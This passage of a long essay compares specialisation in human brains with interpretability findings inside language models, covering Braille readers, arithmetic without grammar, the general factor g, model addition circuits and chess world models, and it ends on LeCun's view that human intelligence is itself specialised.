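Blindness provides a similar test in humans, without surgery. Sadato, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1998), in *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind*, tracked blood flow in the brains of eight skilled Braille readers. A new string of eight Braille letters appeared under the reader's finger every 2.4 seconds, and the reader picked out either the few real words among nonsense strings or the few nonsense strings among real words. Reading increased activity, compared with rest, in the primary visual cortex, which in sighted people is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

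The team then gave simpler touch tasks, such as comparing the angles of two grooves, to six other blind people and ten sighted people. The two groups were about equally accurate, but in the blind group, activity rose in the visual areas and fell in an area that normally processes touch. The sighted group showed the opposite pattern.

Activity alone doesn't prove that the visual cortex was helping. Sadato and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which they briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses. Blind people made more errors reading Braille, but sighted people feeling embossed letters did not. Makin and Krakauer doubt that this shows the visual cortex was assisting with touch. The pulses disrupted reading more when aimed at the visual cortex than at the area that controls the reading hand and processes touch from it, which is odd if the visual cortex is only assisting. Later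 work found that such pulses also disrupt blind people's understanding of words, so the problem may not have been with touch. The pulses can also affect areas beyond their target.

If the visual cortex of blind people does process language, that is an even bigger change of function. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (2011) reports that in people blind from birth, the left visual cortex was more active during ordinary sentences than during garbled ones. The garbled sentences were harder, so effort alone can't explain the activity. In *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011) compared people who had lost their sight at different ages. Only those blind from birth showed more activity in these areas for sentences than for speech played backwards. This change doesn't seem to happen in people who become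 blind as adults.

Other findings suggest that brain areas keep their function and change only which sense they use. Makin and Krakauer describe an area that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people and to the feel of hand shapes in blind people. They also discuss experiments in which researchers cooled parts of deaf cats' brains to switch them off temporarily. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds left the deaf cats almost unable to locate things by sight on one side, but cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on their vision. Some children who had dense cataracts removed at ages up to 12 could see to some extent immediately and were even susceptible to visual illusions, which suggests that blindness had not permanently given their visual cortex over to other abilities.

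Sighted people can show similar changes. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that when 29 sighted adults took a nine-month Braille course, learning to read by touch changed activity across brain areas associated with different senses. Makin and Krakauer interpret such results as signs that the areas could already handle touch and that practice strengthened an existing connection, rather than as reorganisation.

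In their review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a position between these two. They agree that Makin and Krakauer are reasonable to require a new input, a new computation and a useful effect on behaviour for true reorganisation. But they doubt that stronger versions of existing inputs can explain why visual areas in blind people respond to the difficulty of a maths problem or the grammar of a sentence.

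Xiao and colleagues found support for both sides in studies of how brain areas connect. The visual cortex of blind people keeps much of its normal internal layout, including the distinction between areas for central and peripheral vision, but it also becomes more closely linked to networks for language and mental control. The evidence in *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (2026) is also mixed. People blind from birth recognised individual Braille letters using a broad set of areas outside the usual reading area, which seems to keep only part of its normal role.

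Early connections seem to make an area of the cortex much more likely to take on some functions than others, and experience helps determine which one it takes on. So an area's function isn't permanently fixed, but the areas aren't interchangeable either.

### Arithmetic without grammar

An adult brain contains specialized parts, whatever the cortex is like at birth. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe loss of language. The men could match many single words to pictures, but on a test of 100 sentences, none of them did better than chance (50 correct) at telling sentences like "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man".

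Arithmetic has problems with a similar structure. The order of the numbers matters in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, just as the order of the nouns matters in the sentences about the lion. Brackets work a little like clauses within a sentence: 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. These are some of the men's scores:

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
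| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (of 100) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtraction (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Subtraction in both orders (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made 52 errors with brackets, but only seven came from working straight through from left to right. Two of the men also had trouble with number words but could still calculate with written digits. They evidently didn't have to translate a sum into language to solve it.

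Varley and colleagues suggest that language and arithmetic might use separate systems for handling structure, or might share one system that the damage had cut off from language but not from numbers. The scores fit both explanations, so the study doesn't rule out a general mechanism for structure. It also doesn't show that people could learn arithmetic without language, since all three men had learned it long before they fell ill.

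These men are also not typical. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025), roughly 30% of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, and the trouble is usually worst in people who have lost the most language. This pattern is compatible with separate systems, because a stroke can easily damage two neighbouring systems at once, but we would also expect it if the two abilities shared some parts.

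Arithmetic has parts that can fail separately. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) describes a patient who was very bad at recalling number facts but excellent at working out answers from related facts, as someone might get 6 × 7 by adding 6 to 6 × 6. Another patient had lost most arithmetic facts but was outstanding at number Sudoku. An ability that seems like a single task can therefore depend on several processes.

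### A language network and a network for hard tasks

Brain scans of healthy people support the separation between language and arithmetic, although earlier scans often suggested that the two overlapped. One reason is that language areas vary slightly in location from person to person, so averaging many brains can make two neighbouring areas look like one.

In 2011, the neuroscientists Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher located each person's language areas by finding the places in the brain that were more active when the person read sentences than when they read strings of made-up words. These areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, memory tasks, tasks that require ignoring a distraction, and music.

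Two years later, Fedorenko, Kanwisher and John Duncan studied a different set of areas, towards the front and top of the brain. These became more active when a task got harder, whether it involved arithmetic, holding information in mind or resisting a distraction. Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network. Some lie beside language areas, which helps explain the earlier confusion.

These results fit Fodor's original picture better than the Swiss army knife model. The brain has one system that works mainly on language and another that takes part in many kinds of difficult thinking. However, the second system is not a general intelligence that could do everything alone. For example, it helps with a hard question about a photograph, but other areas have to process the image and the words.

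A specialized brain function also can't move to just any spare cortex when its usual area is missing. Makin and Krakauer describe a person born without a left temporal lobe, which normally contains much of the language network. This person's brain processed language in the matching areas on the right, which already do some language processing in most people.

### The general factor in test scores

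People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman summarised this pattern with a single number for each person, now called the general factor or *g*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) reports that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in intelligence test scores. Some people think the discovery of general intelligence settled whether human breadth comes from one general mechanism.

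The general factor summarizes how people differ, but it doesn't describe how anyone thinks. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out that the amount of practice may explain why one person plays chess better than another, but it explains almost nothing about how people play. They also compare thermometers with an economic index. Several thermometers rise together because the temperature has gone up, whereas a rising economic index doesn't cause companies to do well. The general factor could be a cause, like the temperature, or a summary, like the index, and the correlations would look the same either way.

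Researchers who think psychometric g, the general factor in intelligence test scores, is like temperature haven't agreed on what it measures. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (2021) lists mental energy and mental speed among the proposals and describes the debate as still lively.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a single ability at all. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes, and being good at one says nothing about whether a person is good at any other. Each test uses 50 of them, picked at random, and a person's score is the total strength of those 50. A second test also picks 50, and on average half of its picks will be among the first test's processes:

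shared processes = 50 × 50 / 100 = 25

If each process varies equally between people, with variance v, each test's scores have a variance of 50v. The two tests vary together only through the 25 processes they share, so their covariance is 25v:

correlation = 25v / 50v = 0.5

With many tests like these, a statistician would find a general factor that accounted for about half of the variation in scores, which is in the middle of the range for real tests. Yet nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to that factor. The match with real tests depends on the choice of 50 processes per test, so it is not evidence that Thomson was right. If each test used 20 processes, two tests would share about four, and their correlation would be only 0.2.

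In the example, each process takes part in about half of all the tests, so none of them is very specialised. If no two tests shared a process, the correlation would be zero. Thomson's argument therefore counts against a single general ability, but it doesn't support a mind made of completely separate modules.

Critics of Thomson's model say that some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, which is surprising if those tests use few processes. They also say that brain damage sometimes removes one specific ability, whereas a model with so many shared processes predicts broader losses. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid the findings behind these objections are.

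Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway in 2016, changes Thomson's model in a way that helps with the second objection. Tests draw on some processes specific to words, shapes or numbers, and on others that control attention and keep track of a goal. Nearly every difficult test needs some of the control processes, and weakness in these can hold back a person with excellent specific skills. This fits reasonably well with a brain that has both a language network and a multiple-demand network. In this theory, the general factor is still a summary of overlapping processes, but some contribute far more to it than others.

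Mutualism explains the correlations by growth instead of overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that abilities start out separate and help one another develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. They describe the growth of ability i with an equation borrowed from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

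Here xᵢ is the ability's current level, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

If vocabulary and reasoning each help the other with a strength of 0.25, a child whose separate limits are 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning ends up at about 12.3 and 9.1. If the two limits vary equally between children and are uncorrelated, the final abilities will still have a correlation of 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²), or about 0.47, because a child with a high limit for one ability gets a boost in the other.

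The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism, the theory that abilities become correlated by helping one another grow. If it were true, he argued, the general factor should be weaker in young children, but it seems stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Test scores may not be able to settle the matter, because if all the abilities help one another equally, mutualism predicts the same correlations as a model with one general ability. The same caution applies to correlations among AI models' test scores.

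### Special-purpose parts in a broad system

Human breadth depends partly on brain areas that do little except process language, recognise bodies or locate things in space. If having such specialised parts made a system narrow, people would be narrow too. This is a good answer to the argument that a language model is narrow because it is only a collection of special-purpose procedures, perhaps one for adding numbers and another for French verbs.

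The same evidence somewhat weakens one defence of language models, that a brain is one general learning process just as a model is one network with one training objective. The ferret experiments don't prove this, because they establish a common process only for some sensory areas, and the deaf cats and cataract patients suggest that much of the brain's organisation is in place before experience begins. The claim that a brain "only fires neurons" isn't affected, because it is true whether the brain is specialised or uniform.

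Special-purpose parts give a system breadth only if they can work together. An app with four separate programs behind a menu is still four narrow systems. In a person, the brain areas for language, vision and number can all contribute to one problem, with help from a network that takes part in many kinds of hard task. A critic could reasonably say that a language model lacks this cooperation and is more like the app. Testing that claim requires examining the procedures inside the model and how they combine.

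## What researchers have found inside language models

Researchers have to look inside a trained language model to learn how it adds numbers or keeps track of a chess game, because they can't tell from the training objective. So far they have found a mixture of small memorised rules and more general methods, and some parts of the network are used for several tasks.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

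A network's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers can record all of them, but a list of several thousand numbers means little by itself.

Researchers can read the list with a probe, a small program trained to recover a particular fact from the activations. For a network that plays chess, the fact might be whether there is a white knight on f3. If a very simple probe gets this right in new games, the activations must contain the information, but the network may not use it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing factory, though a traveller uses only the information about the streets.

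Researchers change a network's activations to find out which ones it uses to produce an output. In patching, they save some activations from a run on one prompt and insert them into a run on another. In ablation, they replace activations with zero or with an average value. If the output changes as they predicted, those activations probably helped produce it.

Circuit tracing tries to follow a whole chain of steps from prompt to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, the team built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", each active only occasionally and many with a recognisable meaning. The team worked out which features raised or lowered which others, discarded the weak connections,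 and tested the remaining chain by changing activations in the original model.

In their simplest example, the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state first and then its capital, although a more direct shortcut was also active. *ADAG* (2026) notes that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights.

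With this method, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even those explanations leave out most of what the model was doing. These limits make it hard to accept Vannacci's claim that the mechanism of language models is already known.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. For example, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model then combines the two results.

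The estimate of 92 is wrong, but it is close enough to identify the correct sum, 95. Of the nearest numbers ending in 5, 95 is three away and 85 is seven away. Any estimate less than five away from the true sum would also work.

The researchers also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when they traced how it had computed the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

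This experiment covers answers the model gives immediately. A model that writes out its working can write down the carried digit and use it in the next step, so its written calculation could follow the school method even if the model does each small sum differently.

### Rules of thumb and rotating dials

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion weights and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that together produce the answer. In the subtraction 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a little more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. A rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 would still leave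 158, 168 and 178 as candidates, but with enough rules the correct answer, 158, becomes the most likely.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the relevant layers were enough to get most sums right, and researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had enough relevant rules, but together they gave the right answer too little support.

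Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something that sounds much more like an algorithm. They found that three models represent a number as a position on several dials at once, along with a rough measure of its size. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. On a dial with period T, the number a sits at the angle

angle(a) = 2πa / T

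Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. They add up to 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, so the last digit is 5. On the dial with period 100, they add up to 0.95 of a turn, or 95. The other dials help to separate 95 from its neighbours if that reading is imprecise.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for a number in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, with values calculated from the dials and the measure of size. This kept about 86% of the effect of inserting the original activations. They suspect that the model combines the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

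cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

But they couldn't find where the model does this, and they acknowledge that the dials may be only one of several methods it uses.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that favours even results could be responding to the dial with period 2, and one that favours results between 150 and 180 could be responding to the measure of size. Claude's two paths are consistent with this, since one gives the approximate size and the other the last digit. The remaining disagreement is partly about how orderly a set of rules must be to count as an algorithm.

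Longer numbers are a harder test because errors in carrying can spread. Both teams studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single piece of text, and they used only answers that fit in one piece. Later, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reported that the activations for each digit of an answer fall into groups, and that each group divides further according to the digit carried in. *Close enough?* (2026) models errors as noise pushing this carry signal over a boundary, which makes a digit in a ten-digit sum one too high or too low.

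*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on suitably formatted multiplication problems developed an explicit record of what to carry. The paper suggests that large models rely on rules of thumb because their training data never required systematic carrying. If so, different training could produce a more reliable method in the same architecture.

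### A chess board inside a text predictor

Chess makes it easy to check whether a network keeps track of a situation, because the written moves determine the position exactly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small transformers, with 25 and 50 million weights, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. They learned only to predict the next character of a game's written record, without being given the rules or shown a board.

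The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which plays roughly as well as a modest club player. It wasn't replaying stored games, since in a sample of 100 games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

Karvonen then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to tell whether the square was empty and, if not, which of the twelve kinds of piece stood on it. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in new games. Probes for a network with random weights classified 74.7% correctly, so much of the accuracy doesn't depend on the network's training, but the difference of about 25 percentage points is large.

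He also tested whether the network used this information. He picked a piece the network was about to move and erased that piece from its activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. If the network chose moves using an internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without that piece. Before the change, only 40.5% of its moves were, mostly because it often moved that piece. Afterwards, 92% were. The change also blurred the positions of some other pieces.

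The activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill. After 20 random opening moves, the larger network beat Stockfish in 16.7% of games. When Karvonen shifted the network's activations in the direction associated with strong players, the network won 43.2%. This supports the idea that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did worse on Carlini's puzzles after bizarre moves because it was imitating weak players.

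In an earlier write-up, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen mentions fine-tuning GPT-2 on an equal mixture of web text and chess. The model learned to play chess and could still write plausible English. He gives no scores, but the result is evidence that a single GPT-2 model can hold both abilities, which the separate copies for poetry and chess couldn't establish.

Later research has confirmed some of these findings. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, the board game used in the research that inspired Karvonen's. All seven learned to represent the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

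A representation of the board can still be unreliable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks with 86 million weights each and played them against an opponent that made only legal moves but tried to provoke illegal ones. It succeeded against every network, and against most of them almost every time. A network trained on the same collection of 16 million Lichess games did better, but the opponent still forced an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with familiar moves and in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves.

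Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the networks use the board that a probe recovers. When a network trained on one of the larger collections made an illegal move, the probe's board usually showed that the move was illegal. In those cases, the activations contained the correct position, but the network still made the mistake.

These results don't refute Karvonen's. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while his were most accurate several layers earlier. A network could use its internal board in those earlier layers and then choose a move by other means. Karvonen's intervention is direct evidence that changing the internal board changes the moves. But making 99.8% legal moves in ordinary games clearly didn't mean that such a network had learned the rules of chess in a form that works in every position.

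### Parts that serve several tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses its method for adding numbers in other tasks too, unlike an app that runs a separate program for each menu item. When someone asks what month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

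The team checked this by patching, or inserting activations from one prompt into another. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a question about months. Activations from the question about August made it answer "14", or sometimes "114", to an unrelated sum.

A model can use the same part for several tasks and still do some of them unreliably. The model got only 82% of the month questions right, even when the answer was at most a year away. For many of the questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching showed that it had correctly computed the sum, 30, but then failed to name the right month.

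Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its addition features in academic citations as well as in arithmetic problems, although nobody programmed it to do so. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

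A language model can also use the same internal features for different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" in each language with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of the question, although they had to activate the new features about six times as strongly as normal.

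Languages share the most features in the middle layers. The first and last layers mostly deal with a particular language, as one would expect if they convert words into shared concepts and back. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same pattern, except that the circuits for small grammatical words such as prepositions stay largely separate. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the experiment on opposites in Llama 3.1 8B and found hundreds of neurons that indicated the language and tens that represented the concept. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features are connected more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

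Some features respond to both text and images. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input names it, describes it in another language or shows a photograph. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers at Anthropic raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

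Other parts are specialised. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four basic arithmetic operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation alone. A language model therefore has both specialised parts and parts that serve many tasks, and the shared parts are hard to reconcile with the view that the model is a collection of separate narrow abilities.

### A general factor among models

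Researchers also look for something common to all of a model's abilities by comparing scores across many models. They use the same method that psychologists use for people, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of test questions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that the analogy is mathematical, not cognitive.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and a single factor that explained 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but adds that many of these benchmarks may measure the same thing.

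Smaller samples give less stable results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But the paper also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. It required only five models for a comparison, so neither figure is strong evidence.

A general factor of this kind doesn't show that each model has one general ability. Suppose a hundred companies sell the app with four separate programs, and the richer companies hire better programmers for all four. An app that scored well on translation would usually score well on chess, arithmetic and captions too. A statistician would find a strong general factor, even though the programs inside each app had nothing in common.

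Size could play the part of money among language models. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one, and the largest, which they called comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.7 with size and nothing else connected them, their correlation with each other would be

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

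That is a substantial part of the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. Training data could account for much of the rest, since a developer that can afford a larger network can usually afford more and better text, which improves many abilities at once. Thomson explained the general factor in people by proposing that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes, and this could apply to models too. The addition neurons in Llama are an example of such overlap, but finding them required experiments inside the model.

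### How far the look-up table picture fits

Beckmann and Queloz think a single language model contains a range of methods, from recalled fragments to compact procedures that cover many cases. They accept that models memorise some passages word for word and rely on shallow statistics in places. But they argue against the view that a language model is a practical version of Block's machine, which answers by searching a stored list of conversations.

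Researchers have observed an effect called grokking in small networks. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Then, after a long period with little visible progress, it starts to get new examples right. By some measures the network becomes simpler at about the same time, as if a short rule had replaced a long list. This shows that training can move a network away from memorisation, though not how often that happens in a large language model.

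Yetman asks more narrowly whether models use internal representations or only retrieve stored patterns with some randomness. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. He concludes that representations partly drive what language models do, but leaves open whether the models understand anything.

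Karvonen's chess network is a good test of these conditions. The probes show that it carries information about the board, and the interventions show that this information affects its moves. It also plays legally in games that aren't in its training data. Whether it meets the third condition is doubtful, because Balogh and Jelasity's opponents often led similar networks into illegal moves. The network seems to have a real but fragile representation of the board.

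Some parts of a language model work like small look-up tables, though there is strong evidence that the model as a whole is not one. Claude's feature for 6 + 9, for example, is an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums, like the one people memorise when they learn addition at school. Such a table needs only 100 entries, and with a reliable way to carry, it can help to add numbers of any length.

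Much of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than the models people use:

| Finding | Network | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| An internal chess board that affects moves | Trained only on chess | 25 to 50 million |
| Illegal moves against a hostile opponent | Trained only on chess | 86 million |
| Numbers as positions on dials | GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 | 6 to 8 billion |
| Arithmetic by many rules of thumb | GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 | 6 to 70 billion |
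| One adding mechanism for sums and months | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| Two-path addition and features common to several languages | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public |
| A feature for the same bridge in text and images | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not public |

None of the models studied is a leading model of late 2026. The chess networks show what predicting text can produce, but a model trained on many kinds of text might never develop such an accurate representation of the board. The findings about shared parts are less open to this doubt because they come from general-purpose models. Lindsey and colleagues also found more overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, so sharing may increase with size.

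### What a patchwork means for "narrow"

A neuron that responds only to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 is very narrow. But narrow parts can make up a broad system if they work together, as the specialised areas of the brain do.

A patchwork of rules is a reason to expect uneven performance. A system with one dependable procedure for addition should handle all sums of a given length about equally well. But a system that relies on hundreds of overlapping rules may get most sums right and then fail on one that looks no harder, because the rules happen to give the right answer too little support. Language models often have gaps like this within their range of tasks, and "unreliable" describes such gaps better than "narrow" does.

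"Narrow" fits better when a model's method works for one task but not for a closely related one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a few examples to predict the force on each planet, which anyone who knew Newton's law of gravity could calculate from the masses and positions. Its predictions were poor, and the laws they implied were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned a way to predict orbits that didn't extend to forces. The researchers could not have learned this from its accuracy on orbits alone. A critic who suspects that a language model's ability is narrow in the same way could test the model on a related task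 that depends on the same principle.

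## The view that humans are specialised too

The comparison with brains depends on the premise that people are not narrow. Some researchers reject this premise because they think human intelligence is highly specialised and that calling it general is a mistake. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025.

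### Evolution, chess and blind spots

LeCun sets out the case most fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They think people call human intelligence general either because an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, or because a person can specialise in almost any job, from medicine to plumbing. They object that both reasons are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then find that humans are general.

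Proponents of this view argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival. People find walking easy and chess hard, but walking is much harder than chess for computers. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is.

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player of all time, yet it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. LeCun makes the same point in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google. He argues that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess.

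Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people overlook how specialised they are because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* describes a talk in which LeCun gave an earlier version of this argument. He said that the only problems people can imagine are the ones they can imagine.

The chess argument is about how well people perform, not how many things they can do. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human skill at chess has a low limit, but someone who played chess, cooked, sang and repaired bicycles, all rather badly, would be unskilled without being narrow.

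Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But people also read, prove theorems and fly aeroplanes, so either that range is very wide or people can adapt outside it. The argument from evolution therefore has the same gap as the argument from a language model's training objective.

The point about blind spots is better, though people can discover some of their own. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list several things humans can't do, such as detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. There may be other tasks that nobody can describe. That possibility is a good reason for modesty, but we can't use it to estimate how much people are missing.

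### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They say that a definition of AGI should be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that every popular definition fails at least one of these criteria. For example, no system with finite resources could achieve what Legg and Hutter's measure requires. They consider definitions based on matching people inconsistent because these define a human range of abilities as "general". OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is hard to measure because the list of tasks keeps growing.

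Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as an alternative. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but object to his use of the word "general" and to using human performance as the benchmark.

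They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources has to divide them among its tasks, and training on one task can harm performance on another. For example, they don't expect an AI that also folds laundry to match AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Gato's Atari results fit this argument, since a network trained only on Atari did better than the one trained on all of Gato's tasks. But a system can be broad without being the best at anything, so the success of specialists doesn't make broad systems impossible or useless.

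SAI has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. Their metric is how fast a system learns new tasks, so a system that learns any new board game in a minute but can't learn anything else would score higher than one that takes a week to learn any of a thousand jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the range of learnable tasks matters, but their metric leaves it out, and adding it would bring back the problem of choosing and weighting tasks. They also don't define which tasks are useful, leaving that debate to others.

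A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would also be more general than any person, in the ordinary sense of the word. AlphaZero perhaps offers the best way to reconcile SAI with specialisation. Its one learning method produced a separate specialist for each game, and an SAI could similarly be a very broad learner that produces narrow experts.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that language models are a good route to SAI, partly because errors build up as a model generates text. They cite a formula from one of LeCun's lectures:

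P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the chance of a fatal error in each piece of text, and n is the number of pieces. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 pieces has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But models that reason at length can notice and correct a mistake, and the agents that beat Minecraft's final opponent worked for more than a day. So the formula poorly predicts how current systems perform on long tasks.

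LeCun has also said that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. This standard is testable, and GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against his conclusion, at least for small games.

### LeCun and Hassabis

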